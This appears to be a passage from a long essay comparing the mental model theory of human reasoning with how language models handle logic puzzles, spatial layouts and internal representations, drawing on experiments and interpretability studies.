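Three games are possible: Alan against Betty, Betty against Cheryl, and Betty against David. One of them is enough to show that Betty can be in the game, but it takes all three to show that she must be. The pattern reverses when the correct answer is "no", because one game without a player shows that the player need not be in it, but it takes all three to show that the player can't be. People found questions that needed only one model easier, whether the answer was "yes" or "no".

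This result is harder for rule theories to explain than the one about layouts. Someone who reasons with rules answers "yes, she must" by finding a proof that Betty plays, and "no, he can't" by finding a proof that a player doesn't. For the easier answers, "yes, she can" and "no, he need not", there is no proof to find. A failed search should take at least as long as a successful one, unless people give up quickly. A rule theorist could assume that they do, but would then need to explain why they don't miss more of the proofs that exist.

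### Memory span and second tasks

Psychologists measure working memory with span tests, such as reading a series of sentences and then trying to recall the last word of each. Capon, Handley and Dennis (2003), in *Working memory and reasoning*, found in three experiments that verbal and spatial spans both predicted performance on syllogisms and on reasoning about layouts of five objects. They identified a verbal, a spatial and a general ability underlying the tests. Syllogisms drew on all three, but layouts drew only on the general ability. The layout result is hard to reconcile with the view that mental models are pictures in a spatial store, although the model theory distinguishes models from images.

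These correlations do little to favor models over rules, because someone building a proof also has to remember its intermediate lines. Knowing which answers depend on memory is more useful. *Mental models in propositional reasoning and working memory's central executive* compared the reading span test with a new test, in which people solved simple problems about what a word referred to and remembered the solutions. Both tests predicted the inferences with "if" and "or" that need the most mental work according to the model theory, and the new test predicted them better. Some other answers probably came from superficial strategies that put no load on working memory. Gómez-Veiga and colleagues describe findings in which people with more working memory were less likely to give the answers that need little work.

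A second method is to keep part of a person's working memory busy with another task. André Vandierendonck and Gino De Vooght found that people took longer to read the premises of spatial and temporal problems while doing a visual or spatial task, but not while doing a verbal one. Van der Henst considers this more promising evidence for mental models than the count of layouts. But earlier experiments had found no such interference.

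Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what the problems were about. *Conditional reasoning with a spatial content requires visuo-spatial working memory (2003)* reports that 42 people solved inferences with "if", either with no other task or while tapping out a spatial pattern. The tapping impaired their reasoning only when the content was spatial. This suggests that people use spatial memory to reason about space, but not that they turn every premise into a spatial layout.

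Memory also matters when people have to resist a believable answer. In *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, people made more mistakes while doing a second task when a conclusion's believability conflicted with its validity, but not when the two agreed. The model theory would attribute this to the memory people need to look beyond a believable first model, but any theory in which logic competes with belief makes the same prediction.

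Research on how working memory span relates to the ability to build mental models has produced mixed results. O'Rourke, Pandža and Campbell suggest in *Creation of Spatial Mental Models with Figural Stimuli* that this may be because the usual tests require people to process sentences, so they also measure skill with language. They designed a test with emojis to avoid this.

### Two chains of "or"

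In chains of premises with "or", the number of models and the number of steps can vary separately. Suppose each letter stands for a card that may be in a hand, and the premises are "A or B", "B or C", "C or D" and so on.

If each "or" rules out having both letters, a hand with an A has no B, so it has a C, so it has no D. A hand without an A has a B and a D but no C. There are two possibilities however long the chain is, but getting from the first letter to the last takes one step per premise.

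If each "or" allows both, the only restriction is that two neighboring cards can't both be missing. When the last card is present, the cards before it can form any permitted pattern. When it is missing, the card before it must be present, and the cards before that can form any permitted pattern. Each chain therefore has as many possibilities as the chains one and two cards shorter combined, which gives 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on.

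If we add the premise that there is no A, B follows in one step in the inclusive chain, however long the chain is, but the number of possibilities for the whole set of premises still grows with its length.

| Premises in chain | Exclusive: possibilities | Exclusive: steps from A to last letter | Inclusive: possibilities | Inclusive with "no A": possibilities | Inclusive with "no A": steps to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
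| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 5 | 1 |

If the number of steps makes problems hard, questions about the last letter of an exclusive chain should get harder as the chain gets longer, while questions about B in an inclusive chain should not. If the number of models makes them hard, only the questions about B should get harder.

A reasoner can infer B from the first premise and "no A" alone, and someone who sees this can ignore the other premises. Constant difficulty as the chain gets longer would therefore not refute the model theory, and increasing difficulty might only reflect the extra reading. An experimenter could deal with both problems by putting "no A" last, so that reasoners don't yet know which premises they can ignore, and by asking about B in inclusive and exclusive chains with the same number of premises. Both versions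 then need only one step. With four premises, someone who builds models as they read has to keep track of 13 models in the inclusive chain and two in the exclusive one.

This design also avoids Van der Henst's objection. Someone who used rules to derive everything possible from an exclusive chain would have to store a new relation for every pair of letters, such as that a hand with an A also has a C. An inclusive chain yields almost nothing new, because its premises leave A and C independent. A rule theorist could still say that inclusive "or" is harder to process, but it isn't clear why the added difficulty would grow with the length of the chain when the proof uses only one link.

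The existing evidence comes from shorter problems. As the model theory predicts, people find exclusive "or" easier than inclusive "or", which rule theories could not predict. But one of Rips's results seemed to go against the model theory. Given "if A then C" and "if B then C", people inferred C no more easily from "A and B", which has only one model, than from "A or B". Johnson-Laird replies that the problems were so easy that nearly everyone solved them. When people had to draw their own conclusions, or saw the premises one at a time, "and" was easier than "or".

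### What a language model has instead of working memory

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives the token access to information from all earlier tokens. The premises therefore stay available as long as they remain in the text, whereas a person may forget spoken premises. Sequential work is limited, however, because a long enough chain of steps, each needing the result of the one before, may need more stages than the network has layers.

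Writing a chain of thought removes this constraint, because the network runs again for every token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for inputs of length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Cannot simulate every finite-state machine |
| About log n | Little more; cannot decide whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
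| About n | Can simulate every finite-state machine |
| About n² | Can also decide whether such a path exists |
| Any power of n | Can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some power of n |

A finite-state machine reads symbols one at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The results about what transformers cannot do depend on conjectures that most computer scientists accept.

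The result about paths applies to reasoning with conditionals. If each "if A then B" is a one-way link from A to B, then "if A then Z" follows from a set of conditionals when a path leads from A to Z. When the premises are in a jumbled order, no transformer can answer every such question at every length without writing intermediate text. The length of that text is therefore a computational resource, like time and memory.

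The theorem concerns what some setting of the connections could achieve, and training may not find that setting. It also concerns growth, so it doesn't give the length at which a particular language model will fail. The proofs that writing helps assume a slightly idealized design. A network may also find shortcuts. In an exclusive chain with its premises in order, the first and last cards are both present or both absent if the number of premises is even. A network could count the premises instead of tracing the chain, so an experimenter who wanted to test steps would have to shuffle them.

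The inclusive chain is also useful for testing language models, which can handle far longer chains than people. With 20 premises, the chain allows 28,657 possibilities. A language model that correctly inferred B after writing only a few lines could not have listed them all, so it must have used a shortcut, such as ignoring the premises it didn't need.

Even with the whole text available, a language model doesn't always use the right part of it. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that earlier information interferes with finding later updates much more in language models than in people. It also reports failures when a task demands too much working memory, and cites research that attributes them to attention being spread too thinly on complex tasks. The studies it cites on this are mostly from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show how large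 the effect is in current systems.

### Puzzles that grow

In *ZebraLogic* (2025), Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues tested how well language models solve logic puzzles as the number of possibilities grows. They generated 1,000 puzzles in which a solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in each house and what they drink. A puzzle with N houses and M features has (N!)^M possible grids, which is 216 for three houses and three features and about 25 billion for five of each. Accuracy fell steeply as the grids grew. OpenAI's o1 did best, solving 81% of all the puzzles but fewer than half of the largest ones. The paper calls this decline the "curse of complexity" and reports that larger models and more computation did not remove it.

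Scores had risen by July 2025, when Alibaba reported 95% for an updated version of its Qwen3-235B model. The model answered without a separate thinking stage but could still write out its working. The fall in accuracy seen in the language models of early 2025 was therefore not a fixed limit.

The cause of the fall is also unclear. A larger grid has more possible arrangements, but it also needs more deductions and more clues, which make the text longer. The number of possible grids also differs from the number of mental models a solver needs. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and a solver who uses the clues in a good order may never have more than a few alternatives open. Lin and colleagues also counted how often a standard solving program ran into a contradiction, which comes closer to measuring the alternatives a solver has to try. But that count also tends to be higher for larger puzzles,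 which have more text.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that need a sequence of moves. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well with few discs but failed almost completely beyond a certain number, even when the prompt included the solution procedure.

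Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat has to carry a group across under certain restrictions, had no solution. When he asked for a program that would print the Hanoi moves, the models did well. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models easily solved river crossings that had a solution, including some with more than 100 pairs of travelers. But they still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight discs, or 255 moves, even when they produced the moves in stages. Lawsen was therefore right about the river crossings but only partly right about the Tower of Hanoi.

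This dispute has little bearing on the number-of-models effect, because the Tower of Hanoi has only one arrangement at any point and a known procedure gives the next move. The puzzle tests how long a solver can carry out steps without a mistake. The number of steps does not fully explain the failures, however, since Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct Hanoi moves but no more than about five on a river crossing that takes 11. The river crossing offers more ways to go wrong at each move, which would fit a difficulty with alternatives, but it is also rarer, so the model had probably seen fewer solutions to it in training.

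A later experiment separated the length of the text from the difficulty of the steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi into its 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a small language model, which saw only the procedure, the previous move and the current arrangement. A vote among several answers decided each move, and every move was correct. No single move was too hard for the small model, so the earlier failures probably came from mistakes that built up over a long text without a vote to correct them. The copies also had no old arrangements to confuse with the current one, just as a person moving real discs sees only where the discs are now.

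## Iconic representation and systems trained on text

Anyone looking at discs on a peg can see that the top one is above the bottom one without being told. In Johnson-Laird's theory, mental models have the same advantage because they are iconic, meaning their parts and relations correspond to those of what they represent. The idea of iconic representation comes from the nineteenth-century logician Charles Sanders Peirce.

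An iconic representation doesn't have to be a picture. A subway map represents the order of its stations iconically, but it doesn't show what they look like. Johnson-Laird points out that people blind from birth have three-dimensional representations of space, and that everyone can represent abstract relations between sets, which aren't visible.

### Reading a relation off a layout

Suppose someone learns that the cup is to the left of the plate and the plate is to the left of the knife. To relate the cup to the knife by formal rules, they need an extra premise, like the one for "taller than":

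*Whatever x, y and z may be, x is left of z provided that x is left of y and y is left of z.*

They then put the cup, the plate and the knife in place of x, y and z, join the two original premises with "and", and apply modus ponens. Someone who uses a mental model does something different:

1. Put a token for the cup in a row.
2. Put a token for the plate to the right of the cup.
3. Put a token for the knife to the right of the plate.
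4. Start at the cup and scan to the right until the knife appears.

The row is now *cup, plate, knife*, and the scan finds the knife, so the cup is to the left of the knife. None of these steps uses a rule of transitivity. The reasoner only needs to know how "left of" determines where a token goes. The row also shows that the plate is between the other two, which neither premise stated.

Order in a row is itself transitive, so the row implicitly contains the rule, but the reasoner doesn't have to know the rule or apply it.

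Johnson-Laird describes a test of this account. People are told about a row in which A is left of B and B is left of C. They also learn that D stands in front of A and E in front of C, and are asked how D is related to E. In another version, E is in front of B, so someone reasoning by rules can skip the transitive step and should find the problem easier. Each version has only one possible layout, so on this account they should be equally hard, and experiments found no reliable difference. This is weak evidence on its own, since the extra step might be too easy to produce a measurable difference.

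In the 1970s, the psychologist George Potts had people read about the order of several items, with the text stating only how neighbors compared. People answered questions about distant items faster than questions about neighbors. This is harder to explain with formal rules, because distant pairs take more steps and should be slower. If people instead represent the items mentally in a row, distant items are easier to tell apart.

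### Vivid images slow reasoning

Markus Knauff and Johnson-Laird found in *Visual imagery can impede reasoning* (2002) that premises that are easy to picture can be harder to reason about. If people reasoned by inspecting mental pictures, such premises should be the easiest. Knauff and Johnson-Laird had asked people to rate how easily various relations brought to mind a visual image or a spatial layout. The table shows the types of relation they found, with the average time for a correct answer in their second experiment, as they reported in *Reasoning and the Visual-Impedance Hypothesis* (2003).

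| Example | Easy to picture? | Easy to lay out in space? | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further north than | No | Yes | 3.5 |
| Above | Yes | Yes | 3.7 |
| Smarter than | No | No | 3.8 |
| Cleaner than | Yes | No | 4.5 |

The 24 participants judged inferences such as "The dog is cleaner than the cat, and the ape is dirtier than the cat, so the dog is cleaner than the ape." They were right 74% of the time, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between types of relation, but they were slower with relations like "cleaner than." Knauff and Johnson-Laird think that someone who hears that a hat is dirtier than a cup imagines a dirty hat and a less dirty cup, and then has to ignore the irrelevant details. When 12 volunteers heard the same problems in a brain scanner, only relations like "cleaner than" activated an area of the visual cortex.

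This counts against the view that people reason with pictures. It is weaker evidence that they reason with spatial layouts, because inferences with "further north than" were not significantly faster than inferences with "smarter than". Someone who favors formal rules could also accept that irrelevant images slow reasoning down.

If images cause the delay, people with aphantasia, who have little or no visual imagery, shouldn't slow down. Damien Le Clézio, Maël Delem and colleagues tested this in *The impact of mental images on reasoning* (2026). According to the Aphantasia Network's *Do Mental Pictures Slow Reasoning Down?* (2026), the 57 participants with typical imagery took about 2.4 seconds longer on problems that were easy to picture, which confirms the original finding. The 47 with aphantasia took about 1.7 seconds longer, but the data were too noisy to show whether they had slowed down,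 so the cause of the delay is still unresolved.

### Where models need symbols

In Johnson-Laird's theory, mental models can include symbols that are not iconic. *The processes of inference* explains that a model needs an abstract symbol to represent negation. No arrangement of shapes can show that there is no triangle, since a gap might only mean that nobody has mentioned one. The reasoner needs a mark for "not", like the red line through the cigarette on a no-smoking sign. Possibility raises the same problem, because a model of a triangle has the same parts whether the triangle exists or only might exist. Something else has to record that the model is one alternative among several.

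Isabel Orenes studied negation by tracking people's eye movements as they heard sentences such as "because he was not hungry, he did not order a salad" and looked at the words "salad", "no salad", "soup" and "no soup". A listener could represent the negation with a symbol, as in "no salad", or imagine what the man might have ordered instead, such as soup. *Isabel Orenes on perceiving negations* (2021) reports that people seem to find the symbolic version easier to process. The printed words may have encouraged this, and pictures of food might have given a different result.

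These concessions limit how useful iconicity is for a comparison with language models. On either theory, someone who works out "A or B; not A; so B" needs symbols. Iconicity matters most for reasoning about space, time and other kinds of order, so a system without iconic models should do badly on these subjects.

### The argument from text

The argument that a language model could not have iconic models goes like this:

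1. Text is a string of symbols.
2. Symbols do not share structure with what they describe. The word "cup" has no handle.
3. So a system trained on text has nothing from which to build iconic models.

The first premise is correct. The second is true of nearly all single words but not of all text. For example, "She locked the door, caught the bus and reached the office" puts the events in the order in which they happened. In one extension of the model theory, people represent "before" and "after" on a mental time line, and a story told in order already has that structure. Coordinates in computer code also preserve spatial relations, because a point at 9 is further along than a point at 5. Plain-text mazes and chess diagrams are pictures drawn with characters.

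However, a language model receives such a drawing as a sequence of tokens, not as the picture a person sees. In a maze 20 characters wide, the square directly below another comes 21 characters later, counting the line break, and one token may cover several characters, so the network has to work out which squares are above which. A row of words is simpler because the tokens are in the same order as the objects.

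The argument is weakest in its step to the conclusion. People build mental layouts of a table setting from spoken sentences, which resemble the setting no more than written ones do. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* describes how Johnson-Laird's theory explains this: people first encode the premises as sentence-like propositions, then use these to construct a model, and may also form an image from it. So the theory itself requires that a system can construct an iconic model from symbols.

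A defender of the argument can reply that people learn what "left" means by looking and moving, which a language model never does. This is a better argument, but it concerns experience rather than the structure of text. People blind from birth also learn the word, so sight isn't necessary, though they still have touch and movement.

Training also rewards a network for representing layouts, because text contains many directions, floor plans and descriptions of rooms, and a network that kept track of where things were would predict the next word better. Its internal states could then have a spatial structure that its input lacks. The next section describes networks that developed such a structure for the positions on a game board. Whether language models develop one for everyday space is an empirical question.

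### Pulleys described in code

Cole Robertson and Philip Wolff studied that question using pulley systems in *LLM world models are mental*. Psychologists have long used pulleys to study how people simulate machines in their heads. The language models received the diagrams only as source code in TikZ, a language for drawing figures.

In Study 1, the language models had to estimate mechanical advantage, the factor by which a pulley system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With a mechanical advantage of 2, a person pulls half as hard but has to pull the rope twice as far as the weight moves. Robertson and Wolff designed two systems for each value from 1 to 5. They varied the number of pulleys, the height of the ceiling, the size of the pulleys and the thickness of the rope, which gave 810 diagrams. They added code for parts that belonged to no system, so that the models could not infer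 the answer from the length of the code.

Study 2 paired each of 30 working systems with a random arrangement of the same parts, and the question was which had the greater mechanical advantage. Study 3 used pairs in which the parts of both systems were connected, but pulling the rope in one transferred no force to the weight. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time in Study 1 and 50% in the others.

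| Model | Study 1: exact value | Study 2: working or jumbled | Study 3: working or only connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 71% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 92% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4 Vision | 23% | 79% | not tested |

In Study 1, the models beat guessing only slightly, but their estimates tended to rise with the true mechanical advantage. The true value explained 42% of the variation in GPT-4o's average estimates and between 4% and 18% for the other models. The models seem mostly to have counted pulleys. That shortcut is sensible because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage, but some pulleys in these diagrams only redirected the rope. After Robertson and Wolff controlled for the number of pulleys and other features, a higher true value went with a higher estimate only for GPT-4o. The models did largely ignore the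 ceiling height, the rope thickness and the stray parts.

The results of Study 2 look much better, but the explanations that came with them were often wrong. In one case, GPT-4 picked the working system and explained that it had more pulleys, when both had three. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models had some internal representation of how the parts fitted together, which their written reasoning did not reflect. A simpler explanation is that placing parts at random leaves ropes that lead nowhere, and a model could detect the mismatched coordinates without understanding pulleys.

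Study 3 removed that clue, and performance fell to the level of guessing. GPT-4o scored 55%, slightly better than chance, but doing well on a pair did not predict doing well on the same pair with left and right swapped, so Robertson and Wolff attributed the score to a statistical accident. They conclude that the models may have internal world models that capture which parts matter and roughly where they are, but not how the parts connect. They add that it isn't possible to tell from outputs alone whether such world models exist.

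The missing part is what an iconic model of a pulley system would need, since force passes between components through their connections. But Robertson and Wolff did not test people on the code, and many people would probably fail without drawing the diagram. The study also doesn't test training on text alone, because GPT-4o, GPT-4 Vision and Claude 3 Opus can all take images. All four models are several generations old, so their failure in Study 3 doesn't show that current systems would fail.

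### Seeing the room from somewhere else

Tests of spatial layouts began before the pulley experiments. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) summarizes studies in which language models solved some spatial problems stated in words, especially with a chain of thought, but did worse when the wording changed or the problem needed more steps.

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, describing the contents of 100 simulated houses in eight languages. Some questions asked for facts about single objects, and others required a change of viewpoint, such as working out that west is on your right when you face south. They tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI also trained on images, and text-only systems such as Llama-3.1-8B.

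All the models did much worse when they had to change viewpoint. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 89% of the simple facts right in English but only about a quarter of the viewpoint questions. The other models also scored less than half as well on viewpoint questions as on simple facts, except for one very small model whose score on simple facts was too low for a meaningful comparison. Training on images evidently did not prevent the problem.

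Someone with a layout in mind can answer a viewpoint question by imagining standing in a different place, while someone with a list of sentences has to convert each relation separately. We would therefore expect the drop in accuracy if the models kept something like the sentences. But Pan and colleagues also ran a small test on people, who scored 0% on viewpoint questions in every language. The researchers attribute both results to the limits of working memory when a scene is described only in text.

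The human score of zero is suspicious, since some of the viewpoint tasks were yes-or-no questions, which people can get right by guessing. Pan and colleagues describe the items people failed as hard, so the human test may have used a difficult selection. Still, the result shows that failing these questions doesn't prove a system lacks iconic models, because people are thought to have them and failed too.

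A chain-of-thought prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on viewpoint questions by 32 percentage points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16. Presenting the scene as structured data instead of English sentences hardly changed GPT-4o's score on these questions, which went from 32% to 34%. It helped more when GPT-4o had to keep track of changes in the house, raising the score from 52% to 62%. Structured input seems to help a model track where things are, but not work out how the scene looks from another position.

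Fast and mid-sized models, at least, therefore still had difficulty with viewpoints in 2026. Pan and colleagues left reasoning models with long chains of thought for later work, so their study doesn't show whether the most capable systems have the same difficulty.

### Drawing without having seen

Few tests can show the effects of training on text alone, because most leading models have also learned from images. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) avoided this problem by testing eight models trained only on text and code, with between 8 and 34 billion parameters. Each model wrote short programs that drew pictures on a 24-by-24 grid.

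In one task, the prompt specified every shape, for example a red circle centered at row 12, column 12, with a radius of 10 squares. All the models did this almost perfectly, and 98% of their attempts passed. In the other task, the prompt only named something to draw, and the model had to decide where everything went. Two vision-language models, which take both images and text, rated the results from 0 to 5. The stricter judge's average scores ranged from 3.57 for GLM-4 32B to 1.75 for CodeLlama 34B. The other judge gave scores almost a point higher but ranked the models in the same order.

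All eight models could turn a given layout into code, so the differences between them most likely come from how well each could compose a layout. The five best models also did better on scenes with several elements than on single recognizable things such as flags and everyday objects. One explanation is that text contains a lot about where things are in relation to one another and much less about what they look like. That would fit the distinction between spatial models and visual images.

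All the models also scored higher when they drew in SVG, a common web graphics format, than when they used drawing commands the experimenters had invented. Language models see a lot of SVG in training, and Nedungadi and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement came from memorized drawings. They also found a rough layout in the networks' internal activity before any drawing began, but it contained only what the prompt implied.

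### Puzzles for the mind's eye

Some psychologists have argued that certain puzzles can be solved only with mental pictures. In one, people imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, attach a capital J to the bottom in the center, and say what the result looks like (an umbrella). Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah introduced such puzzles in 1989. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) adapted 12 of them to test language models and added 48 new ones that the models could not have seen in training.

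McCarty and Morales gave the puzzles in words to language models and to 100 people, who each heard 15 of them and were not allowed to draw. The two researchers and a separate group of people rated how well each answer fitted the final shape, from 1 to 5.

| Solver | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
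| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| Qwen 3 VL (text and images) | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 (text only) | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro clearly beat people. o3's lead was smaller and did not meet the stricter threshold McCarty and Morales set because they made many comparisons. Older and open-weight models did badly.

GPT-5's rating rose from 2.04 with the least reasoning to 3.35 with the most. This suggests that the model did much of the task in its chain of thought, where it could write down the position of each part. People had to hold the shape in their heads, so the comparison favored the models. A fairer comparison would let people take notes in words.

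McCarty and Morales offer three explanations. The models might work entirely with propositions, they might work with propositions that also reflect what they learned from images, or they might form something like pictures. McCarty and Morales think propositions are the most likely basis, but they also consider that a system might represent spatial relations without representing what objects look like. Johnson-Laird holds a similar view of people. A network that kept track of the curve of the D above the hook of the J would have an iconic model without a picture. Good answers can't show which of these a language model uses, but they refute the claim that a system has to produce pictures to solve these puzzles.

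One participant in the experiment had the lowest possible score on a visual imagery questionnaire and still did better than all but four of the other 99. This is only one person, but it fits the wider finding that people with aphantasia do almost as well as others on tasks that seem to need images.

### Text and images compared

*Artificial Phantasia* found that using images did not improve language models' performance, though it should have if they lack iconic models because they have only text. When o3 had to generate an image at each step and use it, its average rating fell from 3.13 to 2.77. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about equally well with and without images. Image generators often put parts in the wrong places, so the models may have been working from inaccurate images.

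The closest comparison between training on text alone and training on text and images is between Qwen 3 and Qwen 3 VL. Qwen 3 VL, which was trained on images, scored higher, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Both scored so far below people that the result mostly shows neither could do the task.

Supplying pictures doesn't reliably help either. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) tested whether people and language models could choose a substitute for a missing tool. In one question, they had to choose a balloon, a saucepan lid, a beach towel or a chef's hat to take a hot cake out of the oven without mittens. In the first experiment, which used only words, GPT-4o with a chain of thought chose correctly 85% of the time, about as often as people. A second experiment replaced the words for the objects with pictures. People and GPT-4o did about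 as well as before, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse.

Of the people tested, 65% said they solved the problems by visualizing them. GPT-4o matched people's accuracy from words alone, though its training also included images. The puzzles depend on properties such as softness and resistance to heat, which people often write about, so they are a weaker test of spatial representation than the pulley or viewpoint questions.

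More recent systems still have trouble with spatial questions when they are given images. *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, which takes images as well as text, on questions about what was visible, where objects were and where the viewer was. It averaged 59.2 out of 100. When it was prompted to describe the spatial layout before answering, its average rose only to 60.4. Its score on estimating the viewer's position rose from 22.8 to 31.9, but its score on simpler judgments about that position fell from 71.4 to 54.3.

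These failures persist in models that have learned from images, so a lack of pictures in training can't fully explain them. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest score on the imagery puzzles, which described the letters and their positions in words. It seems to handle a layout better when the parts are already described than when it has to find them in a scene.

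## What has been found inside the networks

A language model's answers and written reasoning are indirect evidence about what it represents. Researchers can also record every number a network computes and change any of them while it runs. For deep learning systems, this is the closest equivalent to the third step of Johnson-Laird and Ragni's test, because a network's code does not show what it learned.

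### Probes and interventions

As a transformer processes a token, each layer adds its results to a long list of numbers, the token's activations. A probe is a simple program trained to read a fact from these numbers. Suppose an experimenter has thousands of passages about lost keys and knows where the keys are in each. They record a network's activations at the end of every passage and train a probe on the activations from most of the passages. If the probe can then locate the keys in the remaining passages from the activations alone, the activations contain that information.

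But the network might not use the information, and a powerful probe might work out the location itself from traces of the words. Researchers therefore compare the results with those of a probe on an untrained network, and often use linear probes, which can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results.

Researchers have to intervene in the network to test whether it uses the information. They can change the activations so that the probe's output changes from "car" to "kitchen", let the network continue, and check whether its answer changes to match. They can also copy in activations from a run on a different text (patching) or replace a component's output with its average (ablation).

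Mental models and formal rules both require a reasoner to store where the keys might be, so finding that information in a network doesn't favor either account. How the network represents the information and gets from it to an answer is better evidence.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw only lists of moves such as C5 and D6, never the board or the rules, but the next move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained only on games that used three of the four possible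 opening moves did almost as well.

The network's activations encoded the state of the board. The best nonlinear probe misjudged 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe indicated a different disc on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were unchanged. The method also worked for arrangements that no legal game can produce, so the network was not just recalling similar games.

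*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a simpler description of the same network. Linear probes had done badly at reading whether a disc was black or white, but they read 99.6% of squares correctly when trained to read whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, all learned the layout of the board.

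The network's representation of the board has a separate part for each square, as a mental model in Johnson-Laird's sense would. But a list of 64 facts such as "C4 is mine" would have the same content, so an iconic representation would also have to reflect which squares are next to each other. Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weights and found that they formed a rough grid, but a jumbled version of the grid also appeared for the untrained network.

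The network seems to compute the board using something more like rules. Researchers who later examined its internal workings found a unit that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and other units correct it. Their best guess was that the network relies on many such local rules. Each applies only to particular squares, so it isn't a formal rule, which would work for any line on the board.

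The network also doesn't always need the full board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. Simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the board state encoded in the activations still changed the predictions, so the network probably had more than one method. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) found that when Othello networks learned a new task from a few examples, they tended to extrapolate from which moves were legal next rather than from the full board.

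The moves so far in an Othello game determine every disc on the board, so the network only has to represent one situation, not the alternative possibilities that are central to Johnson-Laird's theory.

### Several hidden states at once

Some networks do have to deal with alternatives. Suppose a machine repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know where the machine is in its cycle, but each digit provides evidence. The table shows the probabilities that a perfect observer would assign.

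| Digits seen | Next digit must be 0 | Next digit must be 1 | Next digit is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a belief state, meaning a probability for each hidden state of the process that produces the text. When a new token x arrives, the observer updates the probabilities by the rule

P(new state s′) ∝ Σ P(old state s) × P(x and s′ | s)

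and rescales them to add up to 1. In the first row and the third, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two belief states lead to different predictions later.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on text from processes of this kind, each with three to five hidden states. They used linear probes to look for the belief states in the activations. For one process, the correct belief states form a fractal when plotted, and the probe recovered it. The probe failed when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which text.

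In another process, two random digits came before a third that depended on both, so many different belief states gave the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's activations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) but matched distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that it would need only later. The researchers used probes without interventions and say that they did not test whether the network uses the belief states for updating.

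Later work used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary text while pushing its activations in one of eight directions and changing the direction from time to time. A new transformer trained on this text had to infer which direction was active. A probe on its activations identified the direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew how the text was made and about 12% for guessing.

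In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, and the model's predictions gradually came to match it. The model's activations for different averages lay along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the predicted average shifted and the spread stayed roughly right. When they moved the activations in a straight line, the predictions became too spread out. These effects are evidence that the model uses the representation.

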